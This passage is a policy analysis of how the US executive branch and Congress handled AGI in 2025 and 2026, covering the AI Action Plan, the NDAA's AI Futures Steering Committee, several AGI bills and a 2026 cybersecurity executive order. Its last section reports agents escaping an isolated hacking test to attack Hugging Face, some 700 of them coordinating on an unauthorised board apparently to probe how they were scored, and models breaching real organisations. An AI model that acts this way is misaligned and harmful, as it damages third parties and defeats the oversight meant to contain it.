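The law firm McDermott Will & Emery described the plan's proposals as nonbinding policy goals in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*. Bullock (2025) similarly wrote in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* that the plan's value would depend on the orders and agency actions that followed. On the day the plan was released, Trump signed three executive orders, on permits for data centres, exports of American AI, and political bias in the models that agencies buy. None concerned testing of frontier models, theft of model weights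 or research on AI control, so the parts of the plan most relevant to AGI began with the least legal force.

A search of the plan for "AGI", "superintelligence" and "general intelligence" finds nothing. The count is zero for all three. Four passages come near the idea:

- Trump's epigraph speaks of breakthroughs with "the potential to reshape the global balance of power", but he is referring to "transformative technologies such as artificial intelligence", so to AI as one among several.
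- The section on science refers to "increasingly powerful general-purpose models" that show promise in forming hypotheses and designing experiments.
- The section on research expects that future breakthroughs may transform what is possible with AI, as large language models did.
- The section on secure data centres mentions "the vastly expanded capabilities AI systems could have in the future".

Each of these sentences would still make sense if AI were only going to become a better version of what it was in 2025. The last one comes closest to being an exception, but officials used the expected growth in ability to explain why agencies would give AI more secret data, and did not ask how such systems might affect the balance of power.

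### What winning meant

The introduction to the plan begins with "a race to achieve global dominance", but the next sentence suggests that size decides the winner, rather than arriving first. The plan says that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits. A state that believed AI was a decisive strategic asset would say that whoever has the best system first will win, regardless of the number of customers.

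The historical comparisons support the same conclusion. Officials promised an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance at once, and said the country would win "just like we won the space race". The 2021 commission had rejected the comparison with the moon race because American and Chinese researchers worked so closely together. The comparison has another problem when applied to AGI. The 1969 moon landing brought the United States enormous prestige, but the Soviet Union remained a rival superpower for another two decades.

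Most of the policies are also what a government seeking market share would adopt. The Commerce Department was to gather proposals from groups of companies for "full-stack" export packages of chips, models, software, applications and standards, and several agencies would help close the deals. The stated reason was that countries unable to buy American AI would turn to rivals. In the White House (2025) press release, Rubio described the aim as ensuring "that the world continues to run on American technology". A summary on the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* web page adds that "the uses of technology" ultimately create growth, jobs and scientific advances. The plan identifies slow adoption by large organisations as the bottleneck, not the quality of the models.

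The encouragement of open models is the hardest policy to reconcile with a belief that AGI will be decisive. Officials wanted leading American models whose weights anyone in the world could download, because such models might become global standards and so had "geostrategic value". Giving some weights away is a sensible way to get foreign companies to build on American technology if weights are a product. But if they may one day decide the balance of power, the government needs at least a rule about when to stop giving them away. The plan has no such rule and leaves the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer".

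The plan did, however, treat AI capability as important. Its first pillar opens by saying America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world", and its third argues for denying adversaries advanced computing power as a matter of national security. The third pillar recommends checking the location of exported chips and extending controls to the components of chipmaking machines, although the administration had agreed about a week earlier to let Nvidia resume selling one of its AI chips to China. The administration seems to have wanted the best models to sell and to fight with, much as a country wants the best aircraft industry, and it expected the competition to continue.

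### What the plan did about frontier models

| Subject | What the White House recommended | Bodies it named | Duty on AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Test frontier models for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosives risks | CAISI, with expert agencies | None, since testing is "in partnership" with developers |
| Rivals' projects | Collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI | Intelligence agencies, Energy Department, CAISI, two White House offices | None |
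| Rivals' models in use | Look for backdoors and foreign influence, and compare abilities | CAISI, with security agencies | None |
| Data-centre security | Write standards for high-security sites | Pentagon, intelligence agencies, National Security Council, NIST | Only for sites that serve the military and intelligence agencies |
| Theft from developers | Help companies resist hackers and disloyal staff | Pentagon, Homeland Security, CAISI, intelligence agencies | None |
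| Interpretability and control | Start a research programme | The Pentagon's research agency DARPA, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation | None |
| Computing in an emergency | Sign agreements that give the Pentagon priority access | Pentagon | Only for companies that sign |

Officials justified testing American models on the grounds that, since the United States led in AI, the risks in its frontier models were "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries would have "in the near future". The United States could study dangerous abilities first and prepare for the day its rivals had them too. That is a reasonable way to think about models that help hackers, but it assumes that rivals will catch up soon, whereas a decisive strategic asset would let its owner act before they do.

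The recommendation on foreign projects came closer to what a worried government would want. Researchers at IAPS, an AI policy think tank, singled it out in their reactions to the plan. An instruction to collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI would cover a secret Chinese AGI project if there was one, and it would be the natural way to test the 2024 commission's claim. But the plan divides the work among five bodies and does not call for any of them to estimate when a rival might reach a given ability. It does call for the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence to regularly compare the "level of adoption" of AI by the security services of the United States and its rivals.

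The plan set its highest standard in security, requiring data centres that handled the government's most sensitive data to withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". No developer had to meet that standard where it trained its own models, though a spy who wanted the weights of the best American model would have targeted the developer. The plan offered developers help if they wanted it, roughly as Biden's memorandum had.

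Interpretability research tries to explain why a model produces a particular output, and control research looks for ways to keep a system from doing harm even if it behaves badly. The White House admitted that technologists often cannot explain a model's output, and said it was acting because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence. Both kinds of research would also be useful if an AGI turned against its makers. How useful depends on funding, and the plan did not specify an amount.

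Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* reports that safety groups were pleasantly surprised by the AI Action Plan's sections on interpretability, evaluations, export controls and biosecurity. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, still called the plan a "missed opportunity" to discuss loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and people cannot stop them. AEI, a conservative think tank, liked the plan's focus on competitiveness, but its *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient* called the plan "conspicuously silent" on AGI and superintelligence and expressed concern that this left the country vulnerable to machines that could outthink their creators.

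Others thought the silence was an advantage. CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) argued that the term has no clear definition, that it matters to industry insiders but not to the questions that should guide policy, and that alarming predictions bring AI companies more users and revenue. The 2024 commission's muddled definition supports the point about definitions, but a government can prepare for a specific ability without settling what counts as AGI. "A model that can do most of an AI company's research" is a clear enough trigger for a plan, and Biden's officials had found wording for something similar.

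### Sacks and Krishnan on imminent AGI

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many users were disappointed, and the mood in the industry changed. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had expressed confidence in January about building AGI but was now saying the term was not useful.

Two days after the release, on 9 August, Sacks wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported the post the next day, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) has the full text. Sacks wrote that predictions of doom depended on a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model improves itself, leaves the others behind and soon becomes superintelligent. If that were happening, he argued, the best models would be drawing apart, but they had similar scores,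 companies kept overtaking each other with new releases, and models were developing different strengths, such as coding or mathematics. He added that models were "still at zero" in setting their own goals and needed constant prompting and checking, and that "apocalyptic predictions of job loss are as overhyped as AGI itself".

Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, went further in the weeks after GPT-5 appeared, writing that "this notion of imminent AGI" had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* (2025), a long rebuttal by the AI blogger Mowshowitz, quotes the remark.

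There is a good case for the two officials' scepticism. Take-off is what would turn AGI from a very valuable product into a decisive strategic asset, and Sacks tested that idea against what he could observe. Five American companies were competing at the frontier, which suggested that none had a runaway lead. The policies that follow from expecting imminent AGI are also expensive and hard to reverse. The government might restrict open models, give one company the country's computing power or take over the laboratories, based on forecasts by people who often had a commercial interest in them. Sacks's worst case was "a marriage of corporate and state power", and a national AGI project would be one. By June 2026 he had left his post, and Fortune reported that the former "AI czar" was still warning against nationalisation.

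The fact that a take-off had not happened was weak evidence that it would not happen soon. A take-off is supposed to start when AI systems can do much of the work of AI research, and nobody claimed that models could do that in August 2025. In AI 2027, published four months before Sacks's post, companies stay close together at first, and the leader's advantage becomes enormous only in 2027. Clustered scores in 2025 therefore fit the forecast Sacks was attacking about as well as they fit his own.

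Mowshowitz replied that GPT-5 was only a modest step up from OpenAI's releases earlier that year but a very large one from GPT-4, and that people failed to notice the larger gain because so many models had come out in between. Another commentator he quotes pointed out that OpenAI had given the GPT-5 name to a cheap, fast model, not its best, while an unreleased model had won gold at the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics. The safety researcher Rob Miles thought GPT-5 was about where the trend predicted, and that the trend would transform the world within years if it held.

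Mowshowitz conceded that Krishnan's view was reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year. But power plants, secure sites and intelligence assessments take longer than that, so officials need to know about the next five or ten years. Even Gary Marcus put AGI roughly 8 to 15 years away. An official who accepted his estimate would still have had reason to begin preparing in 2025, if only with a cheap study.

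Sacks had the stronger argument about the summer of 2025, and Krishnan's "proven wrong" overstated what a single product launch could prove. Sacks was more careful. He wrote, "The AI race is highly dynamic so this could change," and warned that there was no guarantee the balance would continue. But the Action Plan, which carried his name and was published seventeen days earlier, did not ask anyone to watch for that change or say what the government would do if it came.

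### The National Security Strategy and the threat assessments

The White House released its National Security Strategy, which sets out the president's priorities in foreign and defence policy, in early December 2025. The strategy describes itself as shorter and more selective than its predecessors. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and it discusses AI mostly alongside other technologies. It says the United States wants its technology and standards in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing to drive the world forward, and should invest in fields that will decide the future of military power, including AI, quantum computing and autonomous systems.

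That last phrase is stronger than anything in the Action Plan, because it includes AI among the things military power will depend on. It still expresses only the second of the weaker beliefs, that AI is an important military tool. An official who thought AGI could settle the contest with China would probably not have listed AI next to quantum computing without saying more. Because the strategy is selective, its omission of AGI is fairly good evidence that AGI was not among the administration's leading concerns that winter, though it is no evidence about what individual officials believed.

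The March 2025 edition of the Annual Threat Assessment, the intelligence agencies' public report to Congress on foreign threats, does not mention AGI. The agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030, and they expected the Chinese military to use large language models for deception and fake news. Leading in AI by 2030 could include building AGI, but the report's examples were smart cities, surveillance, health care and weapons. The 2026 edition gave the same goal and date.

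The absence of AGI from the threat assessment means less than its absence from the strategy. Threat assessments cover foreign dangers, so they would not discuss the chance that an American company would build AGI first. They would cover a Chinese AGI project, but the agencies also brief Congress in secret and might well have kept any such finding out of the public version. Still, the agencies did not publicly support the claim that Beijing was racing to AGI, four months after a congressional commission had based its first recommendation on it.

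### Which steps the administration reached

Neither the 2025 order nor the Action Plan reached "mention" on the six-step scale. Sacks and Krishnan did name AGI, which Biden's order and memorandum did not, but they did so in social media posts meant to play it down. Sacks admitted that things could change, which just about counts as treating AGI as something that may arrive.

The plan included parts of the later steps, but for frontier models in general rather than AGI specifically. CAISI's comparison of American and foreign systems and the intelligence on foreign projects were a start on assessment, though nobody was required to assess when AGI might arrive or what it would do. CAISI also came closest to being an assigned office, with a narrower brief than the institute it replaced. The plan called for investment in several kinds of research but set aside no money for any of them. Protection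 was strict for the government's own data centres but voluntary for the companies that held the model weights.

The plan differs most from Aschenbrenner's prediction on government control of AI. Officials wanted to remove rules from developers, and had already dropped Biden's reporting requirement. The one exception is the recommendation that the Pentagon sign agreements for priority access to computing power in a national emergency. This is a modest version of the White House's plan in AI 2027 to reassign rival companies' data centres. Under the Action Plan, companies would agree to the arrangement in advance, and it would let the military run its AI tools during "a significant conflict".

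## How far did Congress write AGI into law?

The White House left AGI out of its 2025 plans, but Congress put it into law that December. The defence policy act for fiscal year 2026 ordered the Pentagon to form a committee of senior officials to prepare for AI systems that "approach or achieve" AGI. Few members of Congress had worked on AGI. The provision traces back to a short passage in a Senate paper of May 2024.

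### What four senators asked for

The paper was a roadmap for AI policy by two Democrats, Chuck Schumer and Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Schumer was then majority leader. In autumn 2023 the four had held nine closed forums with executives, researchers, unions and campaigners. Most of the roadmap is about research money, workers, elections, privacy and copyright.

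In the passage on AGI, the senators wrote that there was no widespread agreement on what the term meant or how anyone would know that AGI had arrived. They encouraged the "relevant committees" to define it with the help of experts, judge how likely it was and how large its risks were, and then base policy on the answers. This was a sensible order, and doing the work would have amounted to the second of the six steps, assessment. But the four senators were an informal group with no power to instruct a committee. They set no deadline and did not say which committees were relevant.

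### From Rounds's bill to section 1535

Rounds returned to the subject with a short bill on 31 July 2025, eight days after the AI Action Plan appeared. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025) would have required the defence secretary to set up an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. The bill went to the Armed Services Committee, on which he sat.

Bills like this seldom get their own vote, so members try to add them to the yearly defence policy act, which Congress always passes. Kraus (2026) notes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most federal AI laws since ChatGPT have passed this way. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied for the provision, traces the final text to one section in the Senate's defence bill and another in the House's. An earlier version of the defence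 bill defined AGI in the same words as S. 2604, so the texts are clearly related. It is less clear which came first, because the Senate committee approved its defence bill three weeks before Rounds introduced S. 2604.

Negotiators from the two houses published their compromise on 7 December, and it became law on 18 December as section 1535 of the act. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), kept the structure of Rounds's bill but changed much of its wording.

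| | S. 2604, July 2025 | Section 1535, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Co-chairs | Deputy secretary of defence and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The same |
| Other members | Deputy heads of the armed services and the National Guard Bureau, four under secretaries, the chief digital and AI officer, and others the secretary chooses | The same |
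| Definition of AGI | Systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | None |
| Timelines | Analyse the current path of technologies that would support AGI | Analyse their forecast path "across multiple time horizons" |
| Rivals | Assess adversaries' progress towards the goal of AGI | Assess adversaries' uses of AI, including "any pursuit" of AGI |
| Resources | Include purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees | Only "broad resource requirements" |
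| Meetings | No rule | At least once every three months |
| Deadline to set it up | 1 April 2026 | The same |
| Report to Congress | 31 January 2027, with the unclassified part made public | The same |
| End date | 31 December 2027 | The same |

The missing definition probably matters more than the new name, which is the most visible change. The senators had asked for a definition in 2024 and Rounds had written one, but Congress removed it. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* therefore had to use IBM's definition when it reported the compromise. That definition has AGI matching people at "any task", whereas Rounds had required only "most" tasks.

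One argument for leaving the definition out is that officials could have used a fixed one to claim that an alarming new system did not qualify. Congress instead told the committee to write policy for systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, whatever people call them. But two of the duties now refer to "advanced or general purpose" AI where Rounds had written AGI. The chatbots of 2025 were already general-purpose, so the Pentagon could fulfil those two duties by writing about slightly better chatbots.

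Other changes improved the bill. Rounds had asked how far adversaries had got towards "the goal" of AGI, which implied that they had that goal. Congress changed the wording to "any pursuit", which leaves open whether China is trying to build AGI at all. The US-China commission had answered that question in 2024 without showing evidence. Congress also required the committee to consider how commanders would keep oversight when they use AI, and how people could override it.

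Section 1535 clearly reaches "mention", because it concerns systems beyond any that exist. It also comes close to "assessment". It requires the deputy secretary of defence to report to Congress on AGI, which is more than either Biden's memorandum or the Action Plan required of anyone. It falls short because the forecast it requires need not include a date, and because it directs the committee to study effects on military networks, commanders and threats, but not whether the first state to reach AGI could dominate the rest. A careful committee would probably address that question anyway, but the law doesn't require it.

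The committee hardly counts as an assigned office. Its named members include the Pentagon's second-highest civilian and the deputy heads of every armed service, none of whom works mainly on AGI.

### Did the committee ever meet?

In *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) write that as of 30 June 2026 no public materials showed whether the Pentagon had set up the committee by the 1 April deadline or held a first meeting. No announcement seems to have followed by early December. Congress did not require a report on either step, so the Pentagon may still have met the deadline.

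The three analysts worry that the committee could become a formality. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, and its members may hand the work to subordinates with narrower responsibilities and less power to settle disagreements. Even if it runs on time, it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. But the Pentagon has used similar committees to make progress on software and autonomous weapons. The committee also continues for eleven months after the report, though Congress gave it no further tasks for that period.

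On 3 March 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days. His letter, published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), goes further than the law. Banks asked whether AI could become so good at AI research that its abilities would grow very quickly, and whether this could give one side "an enduring AI lead over the other". He also asked whether Chinese leaders were aiming for this and how the United States would find out if they were close.

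This is the feedback loop from the first section, put to the Pentagon as a question for staff work. Banks did not claim to know the answer, and wrote that progress might be rapid or slow. Several of his other questions were equally practical:

- How well could the Pentagon predict what a Chinese model would be able to do before its release?
- What signs, such as power use, cooling or shipments of chips, would reveal a secret data centre?
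- How might China sabotage American AI development?

He suggested that the committee use such questions to tell the intelligence agencies what to collect. Staff briefings are private, so the answers may never become public. The committee's own report should be easier to track, because the law requires the Pentagon to publish the unclassified part.

The Congressional Research Service paid less attention to AGI. Its briefing for members and their staff, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), summarises section 1535 in one sentence about advanced AI strategy and does not mention AGI.

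### Security rules in the same act

Two other sections of the act address the theft of AI but don't mention AGI. Section 6601 directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states. Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to develop security standards for the AI it buys, covering theft, tampering and disloyal staff, and to write them into its contracts.

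Section 1513 is the stronger of the two. Biden's memorandum and Trump's Action Plan offered developers help with security, whereas section 1513 would require companies that want the Pentagon's business to meet a security standard. Developers that do not sell to the Pentagon would be unaffected. Congress also told officials to weigh the standard's benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. In a January 2026 memo on AI strategy, Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

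Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, but as Basumallik and colleagues point out, its definition of a major system excludes any with fewer than 500 users a year and any still purely in research. The most powerful systems might well have few users. The assessments are due on 1 January 2028, the day after the steering committee expires.

### Hawley, Blumenthal and nationalisation

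The most drastic proposal was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced on 29 September 2025. It would have set up a testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Developers would have had to take part before releasing such a model and hand over information on request, including the model's weights. The penalty for refusing would have been at least $1 million a day.

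Hawley and Blumenthal defined artificial superintelligence as AI that could pursue broad goals for long periods without supervision, match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks, and perhaps change itself in ways that escape human control. An AI about as good as people could meet this definition, so their superintelligence overlaps with what Rounds called AGI. Their bill would have required the energy secretary to tell Congress how likely such systems were to emerge and to propose ways to prevent or manage them, and it lists nationalisation as one option.

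The two senators proposed that an official study nationalisation as an option in case superintelligence looked likely. Their bill gave nobody the power to take over a company. As introduced, it made taking part in the testing programme a condition of release, but did not require passing the tests. Even so, two senators from opposite parties had raised state ownership of AI developers in a formal bill, which neither the US-China commission nor either president had done. The bill did not become law.

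By 2026 some members of Congress wanted to halt advanced AI development. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, introduced a bill on 23 September to pause it until safeguards were in place. Greg Casar introduced a companion bill in the House. According to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* (2026), the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and probably low enough to cover GPT-4. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and a separate permanent ban would cover superintelligence. Both bills were still in committee in November.

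These bills treat superintelligence at least as seriously as advocates of racing to AGI do, but as a danger to everyone, including Americans. If Congress passed them, the government would reach control, the last step of recognition.

### Hearings, and how many members spoke up

Members of Congress could raise AGI in hearings without drafting legislation. On 9 April 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee held a hearing largely about the electricity that AI would need. Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the 2021 AI commission, told the committee that if China reached superintelligence first, it would change the balance of power in ways nobody could predict.

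Members were more direct on 25 June, when the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party questioned Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and two other witnesses. The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, said he was working on an AGI Safety Act to make AGI follow human values and the laws that apply to people. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether a country could lose control of its AI and create an independent actor that the whole world would have to deal with. In 2026 Kyle Chan also raised AGI in his House testimony on China's aims.

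A question at a hearing commits nobody, and witnesses made some of the most striking statements, so it helps to count the members involved. The roadmap, the bills, Banks's letter and the June 2025 hearing involve eight senators and three representatives by name. Pat Harrigan, a House Republican, later proposed an AGI programme, and Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for a ban on superintelligence after the 2026 elections, which brings the total to thirteen of the 535 members of Congress. The true number is certainly higher, because other members spoke at hearings or put their names to bills. The only provision to become law came through the two Armed Services committees.

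The votes on the defence act do not show wider support for preparing for AGI. Mondaq's *AI implications in Senate and House committees versions of FY 2026 NDAA* gives the committee votes as 26 to 1 in the Senate and 55 to 2 in the House. The full Senate passed its version by 77 to 20 in October 2025, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). Members were voting on military pay, ships and Ukraine, and many may not have known that the act, which ran to 1,259 pages in its final form, mentioned AGI.

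### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Representative Harrigan of North Carolina drafted the most ambitious AGI provision of the period. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (16 June 2026) would have created an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Harrigan defined AGI as systems that match or exceed human experts in a wide variety of fields, including weapons of mass destruction, hacking, persuasion and self-improvement.

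Under the amendment, officials would have sorted AGI into tiers, run war games and written crisis plans that covered how the Pentagon would work with AI developers and the owners of computing clusters. A dedicated unit would have tracked China's progress and written a classified assessment at least once a year. The Pentagon would have drawn up strategies to protect model weights and research insights from foreign states, and might have borrowed from the Energy Department's rules for Restricted Data, the legal category that covers the design of nuclear weapons.

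The Pentagon would also have had to assess the value of its own "centralized, highly secure" project to develop AGI, along with the project's chain of command, site, staff and defences against Chinese espionage. Unlike the US-China commission, Harrigan wanted officials to determine first whether such a project was worthwhile, and to consider secrecy as part of that assessment.

Harrigan's amendment would have moved the Pentagon up several steps at once. It combined a standing assessment, an office dedicated to AGI and some initial protection, and it required half of the office's technical staff to have graduate-level education or similar experience in AI or a related field. It did not specify an amount of funding. Filing an amendment with the Rules Committee is only a request for a vote, and it is unclear whether the House ever voted on this one.

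The main bills focused on issues other than AGI. The House Armed Services Committee advanced its version of the NDAA in early June, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Armed Services Committee advances $1.15 trillion NDAA after 14 hour debate* (2026). The AI section of the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary lists a department-wide system for AI agents, security standards for those agents, private data centres on military bases and a study of whether soldiers lose skills by relying on AI, but has no item on AGI. The committee also wanted to write the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons into law, with an emphasis on human judgment, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). That would limit what the military may do with AI, regardless of who builds it or how capable it is.

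By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the 2027 defense authorization bill, but the Senate version had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the negotiated text was expected within days and that party and committee leaders had agreed to add three bills restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment. It was not yet public whether the final text would mention AGI.

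Congress was also arguing about who should handle AI. Kasanmascheff (2026) reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, had proposed a select committee to coordinate the Senate's work, and that Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wanted a joint panel of both houses. Some Democrats about to take over existing committees objected that a new panel could complicate work already under way. On 1 December Senate Democrats chose Schumer over Van Hollen as their leader. Schumer's group had asked the committees to define AGI two and a half years earlier. According to Lau and colleagues, he had not said whether he wanted a new panel.

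## What did officials do when frontier models showed serious cyber capabilities in 2026?

Between April and September 2026, the executive branch responded to AI models that could break into computers. It issued an order on testing frontier models, took Anthropic's newest public model offline for 18 days and persuaded OpenAI to restrict one of its models. Aschenbrenner had predicted that a frightening demonstration, such as an AI system breaking into critical infrastructure by itself, would push Washington towards a government AGI project. The events of 2026 were milder, but they came closer to testing his prediction than anything before them.

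### What officials were reacting to

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, the software flaws that attackers use to break into systems. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the model had completed a 32-step simulated network attack. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Anthropic considered the model too risky to distribute widely and shared it with a limited group of companies and institutions. This was meant to let them fix their software before others had the same tool.

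In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers, during a test of hacking ability in which they were supposed to be isolated. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they had mainly been trying to find out how the test scored them. Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests.

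On 1 September OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical cyber level of its safety rules. The April 2025 version of those rules reserved this level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Two days later OpenAI began releasing the model to selected customers, and gave only a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities.

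The Critical rating is a company's judgement of its own product, and the British test used a simulated network. The Hugging Face attack was harder to dismiss, because the victim was a real company and nobody had told the agents to attack it.

### An order after several reversals

The Trump administration had spent 2025 removing rules for AI developers, and for weeks it could not settle on a response to Mythos. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes months of debate, with several abrupt reversals, between officials worried about national security and officials who feared that safety reviews would hold companies back. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. On the same day, Anthropic announced it was expanding access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to 200.

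The final executive order gives the government up to 30 days to examine a model, down from 90 in an earlier draft. In Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), David Sacks, by then a former adviser, called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could fit the review into their other preparations for a release. He said the lawyers had assured him that the 30 days were calendar days.

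At a hearing on 3 June, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, called the order "watered-down" and told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that the draft he had seen was "stronger than strictly voluntary". FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) reports that Bessent replied that the only difference was a shorter deadline for a new clearinghouse, cut from 90 days to 30. This is hard to reconcile with Sacks's account. Both numbers may have changed, but in that case the clearinghouse deadline was not the only difference, and Warner was right that officials had weakened the review.

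### What Executive Order 14409 required

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It begins by crediting American success to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", then says that advanced AI also brings "new national security considerations". It assigns nearly all of its tasks to the government. The due dates below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

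| Task | Lead | Due | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritise the cyber defence of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | 2 July | Government only |
| Prioritise the cyber defence of military systems | Defence secretary | 2 July | Government only |
| Issue security directives and widen access to AI defence tools | CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency | 2 July | Civilian agencies must obey the directives, and others may use the tools |
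| Set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Treasury | 2 July | Voluntary for companies |
| Look for grant money for AI that detects vulnerabilities | White House budget office | 2 July | Government only |
| Expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | 1 August | Government only |
| Write classified benchmarks and a threshold for "covered" models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August | Government only |
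| Design a framework for early access to covered models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August | Voluntary for developers |
| Prioritise prosecution of AI-assisted hacking | Attorney general | None | Everyone, under existing criminal law |

The first two provisions call only for "appropriate and expeditious action", which is too vague for outsiders to check. Under the more specific third provision, CISA was to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Such organisations have few security staff, and an attacker with a model like Mythos could attack all of them at once.

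The clearinghouse was to coordinate companies' scans for software flaws, confirm that reported flaws were real and decide which ones to fix first. Without coordination, several companies using powerful models to scan the same popular software will find many of the same flaws, and the volunteers who maintain the software may receive more reports than they can handle.

Under the order's provisions on frontier models, officials write secret benchmarks for "advanced cyber capabilities", and the NSA's director uses them to decide whether a model counts as a covered frontier model. Developers may request this decision while a model is still in development. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may choose those partners together with officials. The order sets this window before that limited release,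 earlier than the review before public release that news reports often described. Mondaq points out that the order has no criteria for choosing the partners, although early access to such a model is commercially valuable.

According to Sacks, officials intended the framework for models that represent "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not for every new version. A developer could therefore release a series of small improvements without submitting any of them, unless the NSA's benchmarks showed the accumulated gain.

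The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Biden's 2023 order had not allowed officials to block a model either, but it required developers to report large training runs, whereas Trump's order requires nothing from them. The benchmarks under Trump's order cover only hacking, while Biden's memorandum had also asked for tests of biological and chemical risks and of whether a model could automate the development of other dangerous models. Trump's order gives Commerce, which had been the main contact for developers through CAISI, only a consulting role, and does not name CAISI.

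The order provided no new money. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. It also said the voluntary review could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or 30 days was not enough to find the problem. Collecting sensitive details about models and vulnerabilities in federal systems would also give hackers a new target.

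### Which deadlines officials met

The White House announced the clearinghouse on 14 July, twelve days late, under the name Gold Eagle (Gold 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Officials said a team of industry and government engineers would sort and fix security flaws, but they declined to name the companies involved. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the Treasury houses the clearinghouse, which was already operating when officials announced it. According to the White House (2026), the clearinghouse relies on the government's "existing authorities and resources", so Congress had not paid for it separately.

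By the White House's account, the framework for developers was finished on time. The deadline fell on a Saturday, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that an official confirmed on Monday 3 August that the framework was finished but gave no details. The benchmarks and the threshold are classified. The White House also declined to publish the framework, although it is not classified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

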